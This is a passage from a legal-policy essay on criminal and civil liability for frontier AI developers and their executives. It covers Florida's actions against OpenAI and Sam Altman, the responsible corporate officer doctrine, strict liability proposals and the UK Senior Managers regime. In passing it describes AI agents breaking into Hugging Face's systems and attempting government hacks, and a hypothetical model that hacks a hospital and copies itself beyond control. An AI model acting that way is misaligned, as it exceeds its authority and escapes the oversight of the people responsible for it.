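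The state later expanded its investigation to cover the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, in which the suspect also allegedly used ChatGPT. The investigation was still under way in September, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, and Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI. The state is suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a separate civil case.

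On September 8, Uthmeier proposed a law that could make a company criminally liable if an AI system it owns, controls or distributes takes part in a crime. The law would also cover companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's business in Florida. Legislators will not consider it before March 2027 unless there is a special session.

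The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend to be liable. The law's effect depends heavily on that. If prosecutors must prove that a company knew about the particular crime, they will rarely succeed, because a chatbot has far more conversations than staff could read. If they need to prove nothing about the company's knowledge or precautions, the law will convict careful developers along with reckless ones.

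### Treating the model as an employee

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis would keep respondeat superior and change who counts as an employee. He argues that when a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's own. Courts could infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour. A developer whose model hacked the hospital would then be in a similar position to one whose employee did it. Legislators would not have to write a new list of AI crimes, because the existing ones would apply.

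Slabe objects that a pattern may be difficult to prove, and that under respondeat superior the quality of a company's safeguards does not affect whether it is guilty. A careful developer and a careless one would be equally guilty if their models did the same thing. American sentencing guidelines do reduce the fine for a company with an effective compliance programme. Prosecutors also consider such programmes when deciding whether to bring charges, but a careful company still depends on their discretion.

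It is also unclear who the employer would be. If a bank uses a model that OpenAI trained, both companies have some control over it and benefit from its work. And a model that copies itself to outside computers may no longer be under anyone's control. The rule would have to count the developer's earlier control, or it would fail in one of the most dangerous cases.

### An offence of failing to prevent AI harm

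Slabe, who as a policy adviser in Australia led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, proposes a new crime modelled on the British fraud offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. They would not have to match that conduct to an existing crime or show that anyone intended the harm. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

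In the hospital case, the trial would be about what the developer did after its tests showed that the model broke into computers, such as whether it restricted the model's network access or repeated the tests after fixing the problem. The developer would have to answer with evidence. Slabe describes the offence as essentially one of negligence, except that the defendant must disprove negligence. American legislatures can make defendants prove some defences, but the prosecution must prove every element of the crime, so Congress would have to draft the offence carefully.

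Arlen identified an incentive for companies not to look for problems. Putting the burden of proof on the company also weakens that incentive, because a company that ran no tests would struggle to prove that its precautions were reasonable. The offence would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which California's definition of deployment leaves out.

Deciding which precautions are reasonable is harder. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a jury would probably compare the defendant with the others. If they all tested too little, the defendant's testing might look normal. Legislators could require particular tests, but then a developer might run only those.

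The offence would also apply only after harm had occurred. In the earlier example, a company that could be punished only if a skipped test led to an accident needed to have $30 billion at stake to be deterred, but it had only $20 billion to lose. A lower threshold for harm would help. If one skipped test in five led to a smaller incident that courts could punish, a fine of about $3 billion would cancel out the $600 million the company saves by skipping the test. The threshold may therefore matter as much to deterrence as the maximum fine.

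Slabe accepts that offences like this rarely produce convictions, but says their aim is to change how companies behave. Under the British bribery offence, it took until 2018 for a jury to decide whether a company's procedures were adequate. The jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had reported the bribery itself, but the firm was dormant by then and had no money, so the judge imposed no penalty. The case gives large AI companies little reason to be afraid, and it might discourage a small one from reporting itself.

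### Whether managers' own fault will still matter

Petrin expects the law to move further away from blaming individuals. He argues that harms will become harder to trace to one person's mistake as AI systems take over more of a company's decisions. He therefore thinks companies should have their own duty to use AI safely, whether or not any particular person was at fault. Managers would be responsible mainly for maintaining good systems and controls, and much less for their part in any one decision. He suggests that their personal fault may eventually play only "a marginal role".

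Petrin's argument may fit a bank that uses AI to approve thousands of loans a day better than a frontier developer releasing a model. Releases are infrequent, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts a person in charge of the final decision. Petrin acknowledges that individual judgment still dominates the law on managers' duties. His argument also concerns how easily courts can find fault, not whether managers with large bonuses at stake need a personal reason to be careful.

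### Liability without fault

Some scholars would hold developers liable without requiring proof of fault. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would apply strict liability to frontier AI developers in civil cases. He compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals, where someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer would be liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly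 disrupted critical infrastructure. These totals could come from one event or build up over 12 months. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to make its customers bear the cost. Victims could sue for six years after discovering their injuries.

A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that other people have altered.

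An advantage of strict liability, as the institute notes, is that victims do not have to prove what happened inside the company. The institute could have added that developers also have less reason to avoid recording a model's dangers, because victims no longer need the record to prove liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues feared that developers might avoid keeping such records.

Petrin doubts that strict liability suits AI in general, because the risks vary so much between uses, but he would accept it for particular applications. The institute's bill partly meets this objection by covering only the largest models and only catastrophic harm. Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases but rejects it for the criminal offence he proposes. He points out that society loses little by discouraging the transport of nuclear waste, whereas AI has many beneficial uses. He also thinks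 that convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express.

Civil liability also has weaknesses. The institute's bill would apply mainly to disasters, and the developer could not pay for the largest of these. The bill's summary lists no insurance requirement. Weil has proposed compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. This would make developers pay for some of the catastrophic risk while they still can. But civil liability still depends on someone suing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of going to court. A public prosecutor would not have had the same commercial reasons not to act.

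### Fines, shareholders and deferred prosecution

Critics of corporate punishment usually complain that fines become a cost of doing business. They have a good argument against penalties as small as California's $1 million, but legislators can raise the maximum. American courts can also go beyond fines by putting a convicted company on probation for up to five years and ordering it to build a compliance programme under supervision.

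Punishment for a company can go beyond fines. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty over its failure to maintain adequate controls against money laundering. It agreed to pay about $3 billion and accept an independent monitor. A regulator also capped the total assets of its American retail banks, which stopped them from growing. A similar cap on the computing power a developer could use for training might worry its executives more than a fine, because the developer would fall behind its rivals for as long as the cap lasted.

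The complaint that fines fall on innocent shareholders is at least as old as the New York Central case. Shareholders profit when a risky release succeeds, so it seems reasonable for them to lose money when it fails. Some frontier developers also have shareholders with more influence than ordinary investors. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025, and an investor that large can ask difficult questions about safety testing. The stronger version of the complaint is that shareholders may be unable or unwilling to discipline the executive who took the risk, and a larger fine does not fix that.

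Many corporate cases also end without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the company pays a penalty and meets certain conditions. Boeing made such an agreement after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Prosecutors are wary of destroying a large employer, as happened when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed around the time of its 2002 conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned. They might be even more cautious with an AI company that the government sees as important in its competition with China.

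Legislators could make such agreements harder to get. In England a judge must approve each agreement and find that it is in the interests of justice, while American judges have much less power to reject one. England also allows these agreements only for a list of mainly economic crimes. If Parliament adopted Slabe's offence and left it off that list, prosecutors would have to seek a conviction or drop the case.

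A monitor can make a conviction or an agreement more demanding. Monitors are outsiders who check whether the company keeps its promises and report to the prosecutor or court. They would need access to unreleased models and the skill to test them, since reading a developer's policies reveals little about what its models can do. Companies usually pay for their own monitors, and the reports are often confidential, so the public may struggle to judge whether anything has improved.

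Slabe also suggests that a conviction could support an order to withdraw a model or withhold one of its capabilities. Such an order is probably the best answer to the complaint about fines, because it can prevent further harm even when the company has no money left. But it may not require a conviction. In September 2026 Florida asked a civil court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An order to withdraw a model would also come too late if the developer had already published the weights, because other people would have copies.

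Withdrawing the model could also affect the chief executive, depending on how the company pays the $40 million for an on-time release. If most of it comes in shares that the executive cannot sell for several years, the withdrawal would make those shares worth less. If it is a cash bonus due on launch day, the executive could keep it all.

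## The case for punishing the officer who could have prevented it

Punishing the company may leave the chief executive's bonus untouched, and an ordinary prosecution of the chief executive requires proof of what he or she knew. American food and drug law avoids both problems. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive who had the power to prevent certain offences, even if the executive neither took part in them nor knew about them.

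### A drug wholesaler, a supermarket chain and an egg farm

The doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich*, a 1943 U.S. Supreme Court case. Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The jury convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. It could not agree on a verdict for the company.

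An appeals court threw out the conviction, and the Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people. If the law punished only companies, some would treat the penalty as a "license fee" for an illegitimate business, as a congressional committee had put it. He argued that somebody had to bear the risk of bad drugs, and that it should be managers, who could at least find out what the law required, rather than the helpless public. Frankfurter refused to define which employees were close enough to an offence to be guilty of it, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, thought guilt was personal and that Congress should have to say so clearly if it wanted to convict managers who had done nothing wrong themselves.

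The next important defendant was John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. The next year its inspectors found droppings and gnawed packaging in Acme's Baltimore warehouse. When the FDA wrote again, Park consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the vice-president in Baltimore was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found less evidence of rodents but still some contaminated food.

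Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He said that he had relied on dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive. The judge told the jury that Park's job title did not require them to convict him, but that they could convict him even if he had not personally taken part. They had to decide whether his position gave him authority and responsibility in the situation. They convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three in *United States v. Park* (1975).

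Unlike Dotterweich and Park, Jack and Peter DeCoster went to jail. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. About 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs, according to an official estimate cited in the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). Tests had been finding salmonella in the company's hens and barns since 2006, but the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also bribed a federal inspector to release substandard eggs.

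The company pleaded guilty to bribery and other crimes. The DeCosters each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of a year in prison. They said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated, but accepted that they had enough authority to detect the problem and stop the sales. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, and the appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one.

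### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors must show that the company broke the law, for example by keeping food where rodents could reach it. They must also show that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that the officer failed to do so. They do not have to prove that the officer knew about the violation.

An officer can argue in defence that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation, but must produce some evidence of this. Prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it. In Park's case the U.S. Supreme Court said the law does not require what is "objectively impossible", but it gave little help to executives who blame the size of their companies. Even if no president could control daily conditions in Acme's 874 shops, it did not follow that Park could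 do nothing about basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

Delegating the work did not protect Park either. Largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in Philadelphia and Baltimore, so he had notice from the first letter that his system was failing.

Justice Potter Stewart read the majority's test as a negligence standard and agreed with it. He dissented because he thought the trial judge had never explained that standard to the jury and had in effect told jurors to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. Four decades later, when the DeCosters appealed, judges still disagreed about whether the doctrine requires negligence.

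### Why ignorance stops paying

Under ordinary criminal law, an executive who never asks about safety tests can be harder to convict than one who reads every report, because each warning makes recklessness easier to prove. The responsible corporate officer doctrine removes most of that advantage. In the earlier example of many hands, it would give the chief executive a strong personal reason to make sure the engineer's doubt about the test reached them.

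The DeCosters, for example, would have risked much more serious charges if they had tested their eggs, found salmonella and sold the eggs anyway. Under ordinary criminal law, that would have been a reason not to test. Instead, their failure to test after so many signs of contamination in their barns was one of the trial judge's reasons for sending them to prison.

The doctrine can also apply before anyone is hurt. Food law covers food kept in conditions where it may have become contaminated, so Park's prosecutors did not need to show that a customer had fallen ill. A similar AI offence could cover a skipped safety test even if no accident followed.

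In the earlier example, removing the need to prove knowledge might cut the penalty needed for deterrence from $800 million to $133 million. The DeCosters' fines of $100,000 are tiny by comparison, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from prison and damage to an executive's career.

The doctrine makes ignorance much less useful to executives, but they would still have some reason to avoid warnings, especially written ones. Prosecutors used the Philadelphia letter to show that Park could no longer trust his subordinates, and he would have had a better defence if it had never arrived.

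### Prison without proof of fault

Critics of the doctrine object most strongly to prison. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* describes a brief in which business groups argued that the constitutional right to due process rules out a prison sentence for a strict liability offence. They had a fair point about the earlier cases, in which the Supreme Court had approved only fines and, for Dotterweich, probation.

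The three Eighth Circuit judges each took a different view. Judge Diana Murphy held that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for what their employees did. She also thought Congress did not have to require a guilty state of mind, because the penalty was relatively small and a misdemeanour would not gravely damage their reputations. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed to uphold the sentences only because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. He thought a prison sentence without negligence would raise serious constitutional problems.

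Judge Arlen Beam would have overturned the sentences. The government conceded that it had found nobody at Quality Egg who knew the eggs were contaminated, and the federal egg safety rule took effect only in July 2010. Beam called the DeCosters' conduct "almost wholly nonculpable", which is hard to accept given the years of positive tests and the state of the barns. Because their behaviour was so bad, careful executives can learn little from the case about their own risk of prison.

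Gruender's version is probably the best one for AI, for the same reason that Polinsky and Shavell would punish only negligent employees. A negligence test still covers executives who avoid finding out, because a court can ask what they should have known. But the parties at each trial would have to argue about how many questions a reasonable chief executive would have asked.

The constitutional argument also limits the size of the penalty. Murphy relied on a precedent that treated one year in prison as small enough, and contrasted it with a case in which another appeals court had found two years for a felony too severe. A legislature that wanted to imprison AI executives for ten years would probably have to require prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind, which would again reward executives for ignorance.

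A misdemeanour conviction can still badly damage a career. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty under the doctrine and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. The government later excluded them from federal health programmes, which made it very difficult for them to work in the drug industry. A comparable ban on running AI companies would make it harder to call the penalty small.

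### Few industries and few prosecutions

The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies mainly to public-welfare offences, crimes such as selling contaminated food that endanger many people who cannot protect themselves. Congress also named responsible corporate officers in the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act. Crimes under the Clean Water Act require at least negligence, so the doctrine adds less there. It lets prosecutors charge more people, but they must still prove fault.

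Prosecutors rarely use this doctrine. The Eighth Circuit could point to a company president who received three months in 1943, also for selling bad eggs, and to a nine-month sentence in 2011. Prosecutors have good reasons to hold back, since juries may sympathise with someone who knew nothing, and a misdemeanour case takes a lot of work for a modest sentence. But executives who know how seldom such cases arise will put the chance of punishment well below the 30% in the example, so the doctrine deters very little even though it makes convictions easy.

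### Applying the doctrine to a frontier developer

No court has applied the responsible corporate officer doctrine to a frontier developer. The doctrine makes an officer criminally liable for a company's offence, so it applies only where the company's conduct is already a crime. California's SB 53 imposes only civil penalties, and only on the developer. Food and drug law also covers medical devices, which can include software, so officers of a company that sold a model for diagnosing patients might already be open to prosecution. Most uses of a general-purpose model fall outside that law.

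Legislators would therefore need to create a new crime. They could make it an offence to deploy a model that turns out to be dangerous, much like the rule for contaminated food. But companies know how to keep rats out of a warehouse, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a frontier model will be safe. A chief executive might argue that no available test could have found the danger, and prosecutors could reply that the executive could have chosen not to release the model. If courts accepted that reply, the defence of powerlessness would always fail, and the safest way for executives to avoid prosecution would be to release nothing.

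A fairer offence would be deploying a model without carrying out specified tests or fixing specified problems, because an executive can always do those things or wait until someone has done them. The offence should also cover internal use. Somebody would still have to choose the tests and keep them up to date. Food law relies on FDA inspectors for evidence of violations, and an AI offence would need inspectors who could examine unreleased models.

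OpenAI's chief executive, who ordinarily makes the final decision, would be an obvious defendant. Members of its advisory committee could plausibly say they had no power to stop a release. The manager who runs the tests might not be able to say they had no power to prevent a bad test. The Court said in Park's case that more than one person can be liable, so prosecutors could also look at Anthropic's two decision-makers or at members of a Google DeepMind council. A council member with only one vote would have a better defence than a chief executive who could decide alone.

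### California's crime of concealing a danger

Section 387 of California's Penal Code already requires a manager who knows of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice to report it in writing to the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees. The manager must do so within 15 days, or immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager who knowingly fails to do this faces up to three years in custody and a $25,000 fine, and the company faces a fine of up to $1 million.

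Parts of the section fit a frontier developer well. It covers intangible products, and its definition of "manager" includes people with authority over safety, research or testing. A head of safety who discovered a lethal fault in a model might therefore qualify, as might the chief executive.

Other parts of the statute fit badly. The danger must fall under the authority of an agency the statute lists. The list includes the FDA and the federal car safety regulator but not the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53. Normal or foreseeable use must also create a substantial probability of death or serious harm to someone exposed. A 2% chance of a catastrophe would probably not count, however many people it might kill. Prosecutors would have a better case if a developer's own tests showed that its car-driving model often failed to stop for pedestrians.

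Section 387 also does little about wilful ignorance. A manager "knows" of a danger if he or she has information that would convince a reasonable person that it exists, so an executive cannot avoid liability by refusing to believe test results. But an executive can avoid having that information by never ordering the test. The section would work better as a supplement to a testing requirement than as a replacement for one.

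### Executives exposed in Britain, China and France

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes individuals criminally liable for some failures by social media companies and other online services. When Ofcom, the regulator, demands information, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the response. If the company then lies or withholds the information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent that commits a crime. The act also makes it a crime for a company to disobey certain Ofcom orders about protecting children. An officer is guilty too if the company's offence happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. The maximum prison sentence is two years.

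Neglect is close to the American doctrine as Gruender reads it. But the British offence about children arises only after Ofcom has told the company what to fix, so executives have warning before they can be liable. An AI law could copy this by letting a regulator order a developer to repair a fault or restrict a model, and making the responsible officers liable if the company ignored the order. Such an order would come too late to prevent a disaster on the first day of a release, but it could work well for internal use, where smaller incidents might alert the regulator earlier.

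China fines individuals as well as companies. Under amendments to its Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026, a security failure with especially serious consequences can cost a company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and each "directly responsible" manager or employee up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). The amendments also added a general article on AI, but these fines are for breaches of network security duties, not for releasing a dangerous model. A $140,000 fine might frighten an engineer, but it would not change the mind of a chief executive with $40 million at stake.

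French prosecutors have pursued individual executives. In February 2026 investigators searched the Paris office of the social network X as part of a criminal investigation that had grown to cover Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok, the chatbot built into X. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April as the managers of X in fact and in law. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing sexual images of children. A summons is not a charge. Musk's position explains why prosecutors wanted to question him, but to convict him as an accomplice under French law they would have to prove that he helped knowingly.

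### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida is trying to hold a frontier developer's chief executive liable under civil law. On June 1, 2026, it sued Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities in state court, separately from its criminal investigation of the company. The state seeks penalties, damages and court orders for deceptive and unfair business practices, negligence and gross negligence (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026).

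The state's case against Altman rests on his alleged actions. The state accuses him of reckless and wilful conduct and says he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. It also alleges that he took part in or approved the deceptive and unfair practices, benefited from them, and chose which ChatGPT features went into production. Attorney General Uthmeier told reporters that the state named Altman because he had been "very central" to pushing some of those features, according to GDN Online.

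American courts generally hold officers liable for wrongs they personally take part in, even when they act for the company, but a job title alone is not enough. Florida therefore has to prove that Altman was involved, whereas a prosecutor using the responsible corporate officer doctrine would have to prove only that he could have prevented the violation and did not. A chief executive worried about Florida's theory has a reason to delegate the final decision on a release, which OpenAI's framework allows. Under the doctrine, delegating to someone unreliable would not protect him, just as it did not protect Park.

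Altman's involvement also matters for jurisdiction. He lives in California, so Florida must show that its courts have power over him. It argues that he directed conduct that affected people in the state. Two founders of an AI company raised the same issue in an earlier Florida case about chatbots, arguing that they had no connection to the state, as Mealey's reported in *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025).

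So far Florida has made broad allegations about Altman but offered little public evidence of particular decisions. The paragraph about his choice of features, for example, cites no document. Internal messages or approval records could supply that evidence if the case gets far enough for the state to obtain them.

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and "wilful" includes cases where the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $100 million. The amount Altman himself might owe would depend on what he did and who eventually paid.

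So far the courts have dealt with which court should hear the case. By July it was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon, and the state was asking to move it back (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge found that the federal court lacked jurisdiction and returned the case to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether Altman was personally liable.

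As part of this suit, Florida asked on September 28 for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent guardrails. The injunction would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). The state argues that the defendants have publicly endorsed such restraint and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Its evidence includes OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face and attempted hacks of US government websites.

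OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The company has a reasonable point, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue. But a court can act only against the defendants before it, and an injunction could stop a dangerous project without proof that Altman was personally to blame. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

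## The case for naming the responsible manager in advance

Florida is trying to establish after the event what Sam Altman personally decided. British banks, by contrast, must give their regulators a written list of each senior manager's responsibilities before anything goes wrong, and the regulators can punish a manager who handles one of them badly.

### A banking crisis with nobody to blame

After the 2008 financial crisis, the British government spent as much as £133 billion rescuing banks, but regulators took action against very few of the people who had run them. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers, investigated why. Its 2013 report, *Changing banking for good*, describes top bankers who claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decisions.

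Regulators had approved these bankers for their posts, but approval did not tie a banker to any particular duty. When something went wrong, regulators could rarely show whose job it had been to prevent it. The commission called this obstacle an "accountability firewall".

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed that banks assign each key responsibility to one senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or deciding as part of a committee. The Bank of England's *Response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* endorsed the idea, quoting the commission's view that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

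Naming the responsible manager in advance directly addresses the problem of many hands. If the company in the earlier example had made one manager responsible for the reliability of its safety tests, that manager would have had to make sure the engineer's doubt reached the chief executive. An investigator could ask what the manager did to meet that duty without first proving that the manager knew of the doubt.

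### How the regime works

Parliament adopted much of the commission's plan in 2013, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in March 2016. It now covers most regulated financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets.

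A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of operations. It submits a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and keeps a map of how their responsibilities fit together.

Under the duty of responsibility, a regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement in the part of the business the manager was responsible for. The regulator must also show that the manager did not take the steps to prevent the breach that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. It does not have to show that the manager knew about the breach. This standard is close to Judge Gruender's reading of the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which requires negligence. But the usual penalty is a fine or a ban rather than a conviction, and there is less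 room to dispute which manager was responsible.

Certified staff rank below the senior managers and do work that could significantly harm the firm or its customers. The firm must check every year that they are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules apply to nearly everyone, as HSF Kramer's *UK senior managers certification and conduct rules* (2014) explained when the regulators first proposed them. Staff must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, and must be open with regulators. Senior managers must also control their part of the business effectively, delegate only to suitable people, and tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. At a frontier developer, that last rule would require a head of safety to volunteer an alarming test result.

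The commission had wanted to go further by making the responsible managers prove that they took all reasonable steps once regulators had successfully acted against their bank. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) questioned whether this was compatible with the presumption of innocence where criminal proceedings might follow. Parliament passed a version of the requirement anyway, but the government dropped it before it took effect, partly because of its plan to extend the regime to much smaller firms. Regulators therefore have to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, usually from the firm's own records.

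The UK government's *Government response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* also promised a new crime of reckless misconduct by senior bank staff. Parliament created a narrow offence, which a senior manager commits by taking a decision, or failing to prevent one, that causes the bank to fail. The manager must have known that the decision could cause the failure, and their conduct must have fallen far below what one could reasonably expect. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, but prosecutors appear never to have used the offence. A similar offence for AI would not apply if a developer caused a disaster but stayed in business.

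### Carlos Abarca and the failed migration at TSB

The closest match in banking to an unsafe AI deployment is a botched change of computer system. TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' technology. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own system by the end of 2017. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new system. In October 2015 TSB hired Carlos Abarca as its chief information officer. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) on his case, he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he would be supervising the business he had just left.

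Abarca's statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank.

TSB planned to move most of its systems in one weekend in November 2017. By September it clearly would not be ready, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move. But TSB publicly announced a new target, the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before it finished its new plan. That plan soon fell behind too. In January 2018 the bank's risk staff warned that migrating in April would depart from three of the principles TSB had adopted to keep the migration safe. Meanwhile, services that TSB had already moved, including its mobile app and cash machines, kept having problems, some of them caused by defects that testing had missed. TSB still did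 not formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers. On April 4, 2018, it asked the four it considered critical to confirm that they were ready, and three replied within a day. SABIS then wrote to Abarca that it felt "comfortable" about the remaining tests. Most of the confirmations came with caveats about unfinished work. The fourth supplier replied on April 10, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback of continuing to use a copy of the Lloyds system.

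On April 17 Abarca signed a statement for the board, part of a 972-page memo recommending that the migration go ahead. The statement's one paragraph on SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach SABIS's letter or ask for an updated one.

TSB switched systems that weekend. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking and the technology in branches broke down. Going back to the old system was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

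In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. He had relied on a letter that was partly a statement of what SABIS and its suppliers expected to happen, without checking what they had done. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, or had deliberately broken any rules.

A head of safety at a frontier developer could easily make the same mistake, for example by telling the chief executive that a model is ready because an outside testing company expects it to pass the remaining tests. A prosecutor who had to prove recklessness would probably fail if the head of safety honestly believed the model was ready, but a regulator applying the British test could ask what the head of safety had done to check.

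The penalty was much less impressive. The PRA took 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, then subtracted 30% because he agreed to settle. He paid about 38 days' income, five years after the migration. Under the same formula, a chief executive who earned $40 million from an on-time release would pay $4.2 million, but deterring that person from skipping a test in the earlier example would take at least $44 million. The PRA could have raised Abarca's fine to deter others but saw no need to, and it did not ban him.

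The PRA does not appear to have fined TSB's chief executive or directors, although the board oversaw the migration. Naming a manager in advance can concentrate blame on the person who supervised the work and leave out those who wanted it done by a certain date. A version of this rule for AI developers should therefore include the final decision to deploy in the chief executive's list of responsibilities.

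### Few fines and a lighter regime

In the regime's first seven years, regulators appear to have publicly fined only one senior manager under it besides Abarca, the Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. Investigations have been more common, but most have ended without a public penalty. The small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators can rarely prove a case.

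The government and the regulators now aim to halve the burden of the regime, and the government began consulting on changes in July 2025. Most respondents wanted to remove the certification rules from legislation, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Large firms said they had to carry out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents described the certificate as a formality. A bill to make the changes entered Parliament in May 2026.

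In October the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA expects to save firms £229.9 million a year. Firms could also fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA acknowledged it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers have warned that the change could let in unsuitable managers, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

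The proposals keep the duty of responsibility, even for managers who would no longer need regulators' approval. Ten years of experience has persuaded the government that much of the paperwork is not worth its cost, but it still wants to hold senior managers personally responsible. A new regime for AI could leave out most of the paperwork from the start.

### Signing a certificate

American law relies more on signatures. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention, and that they have recently evaluated how well those controls work.

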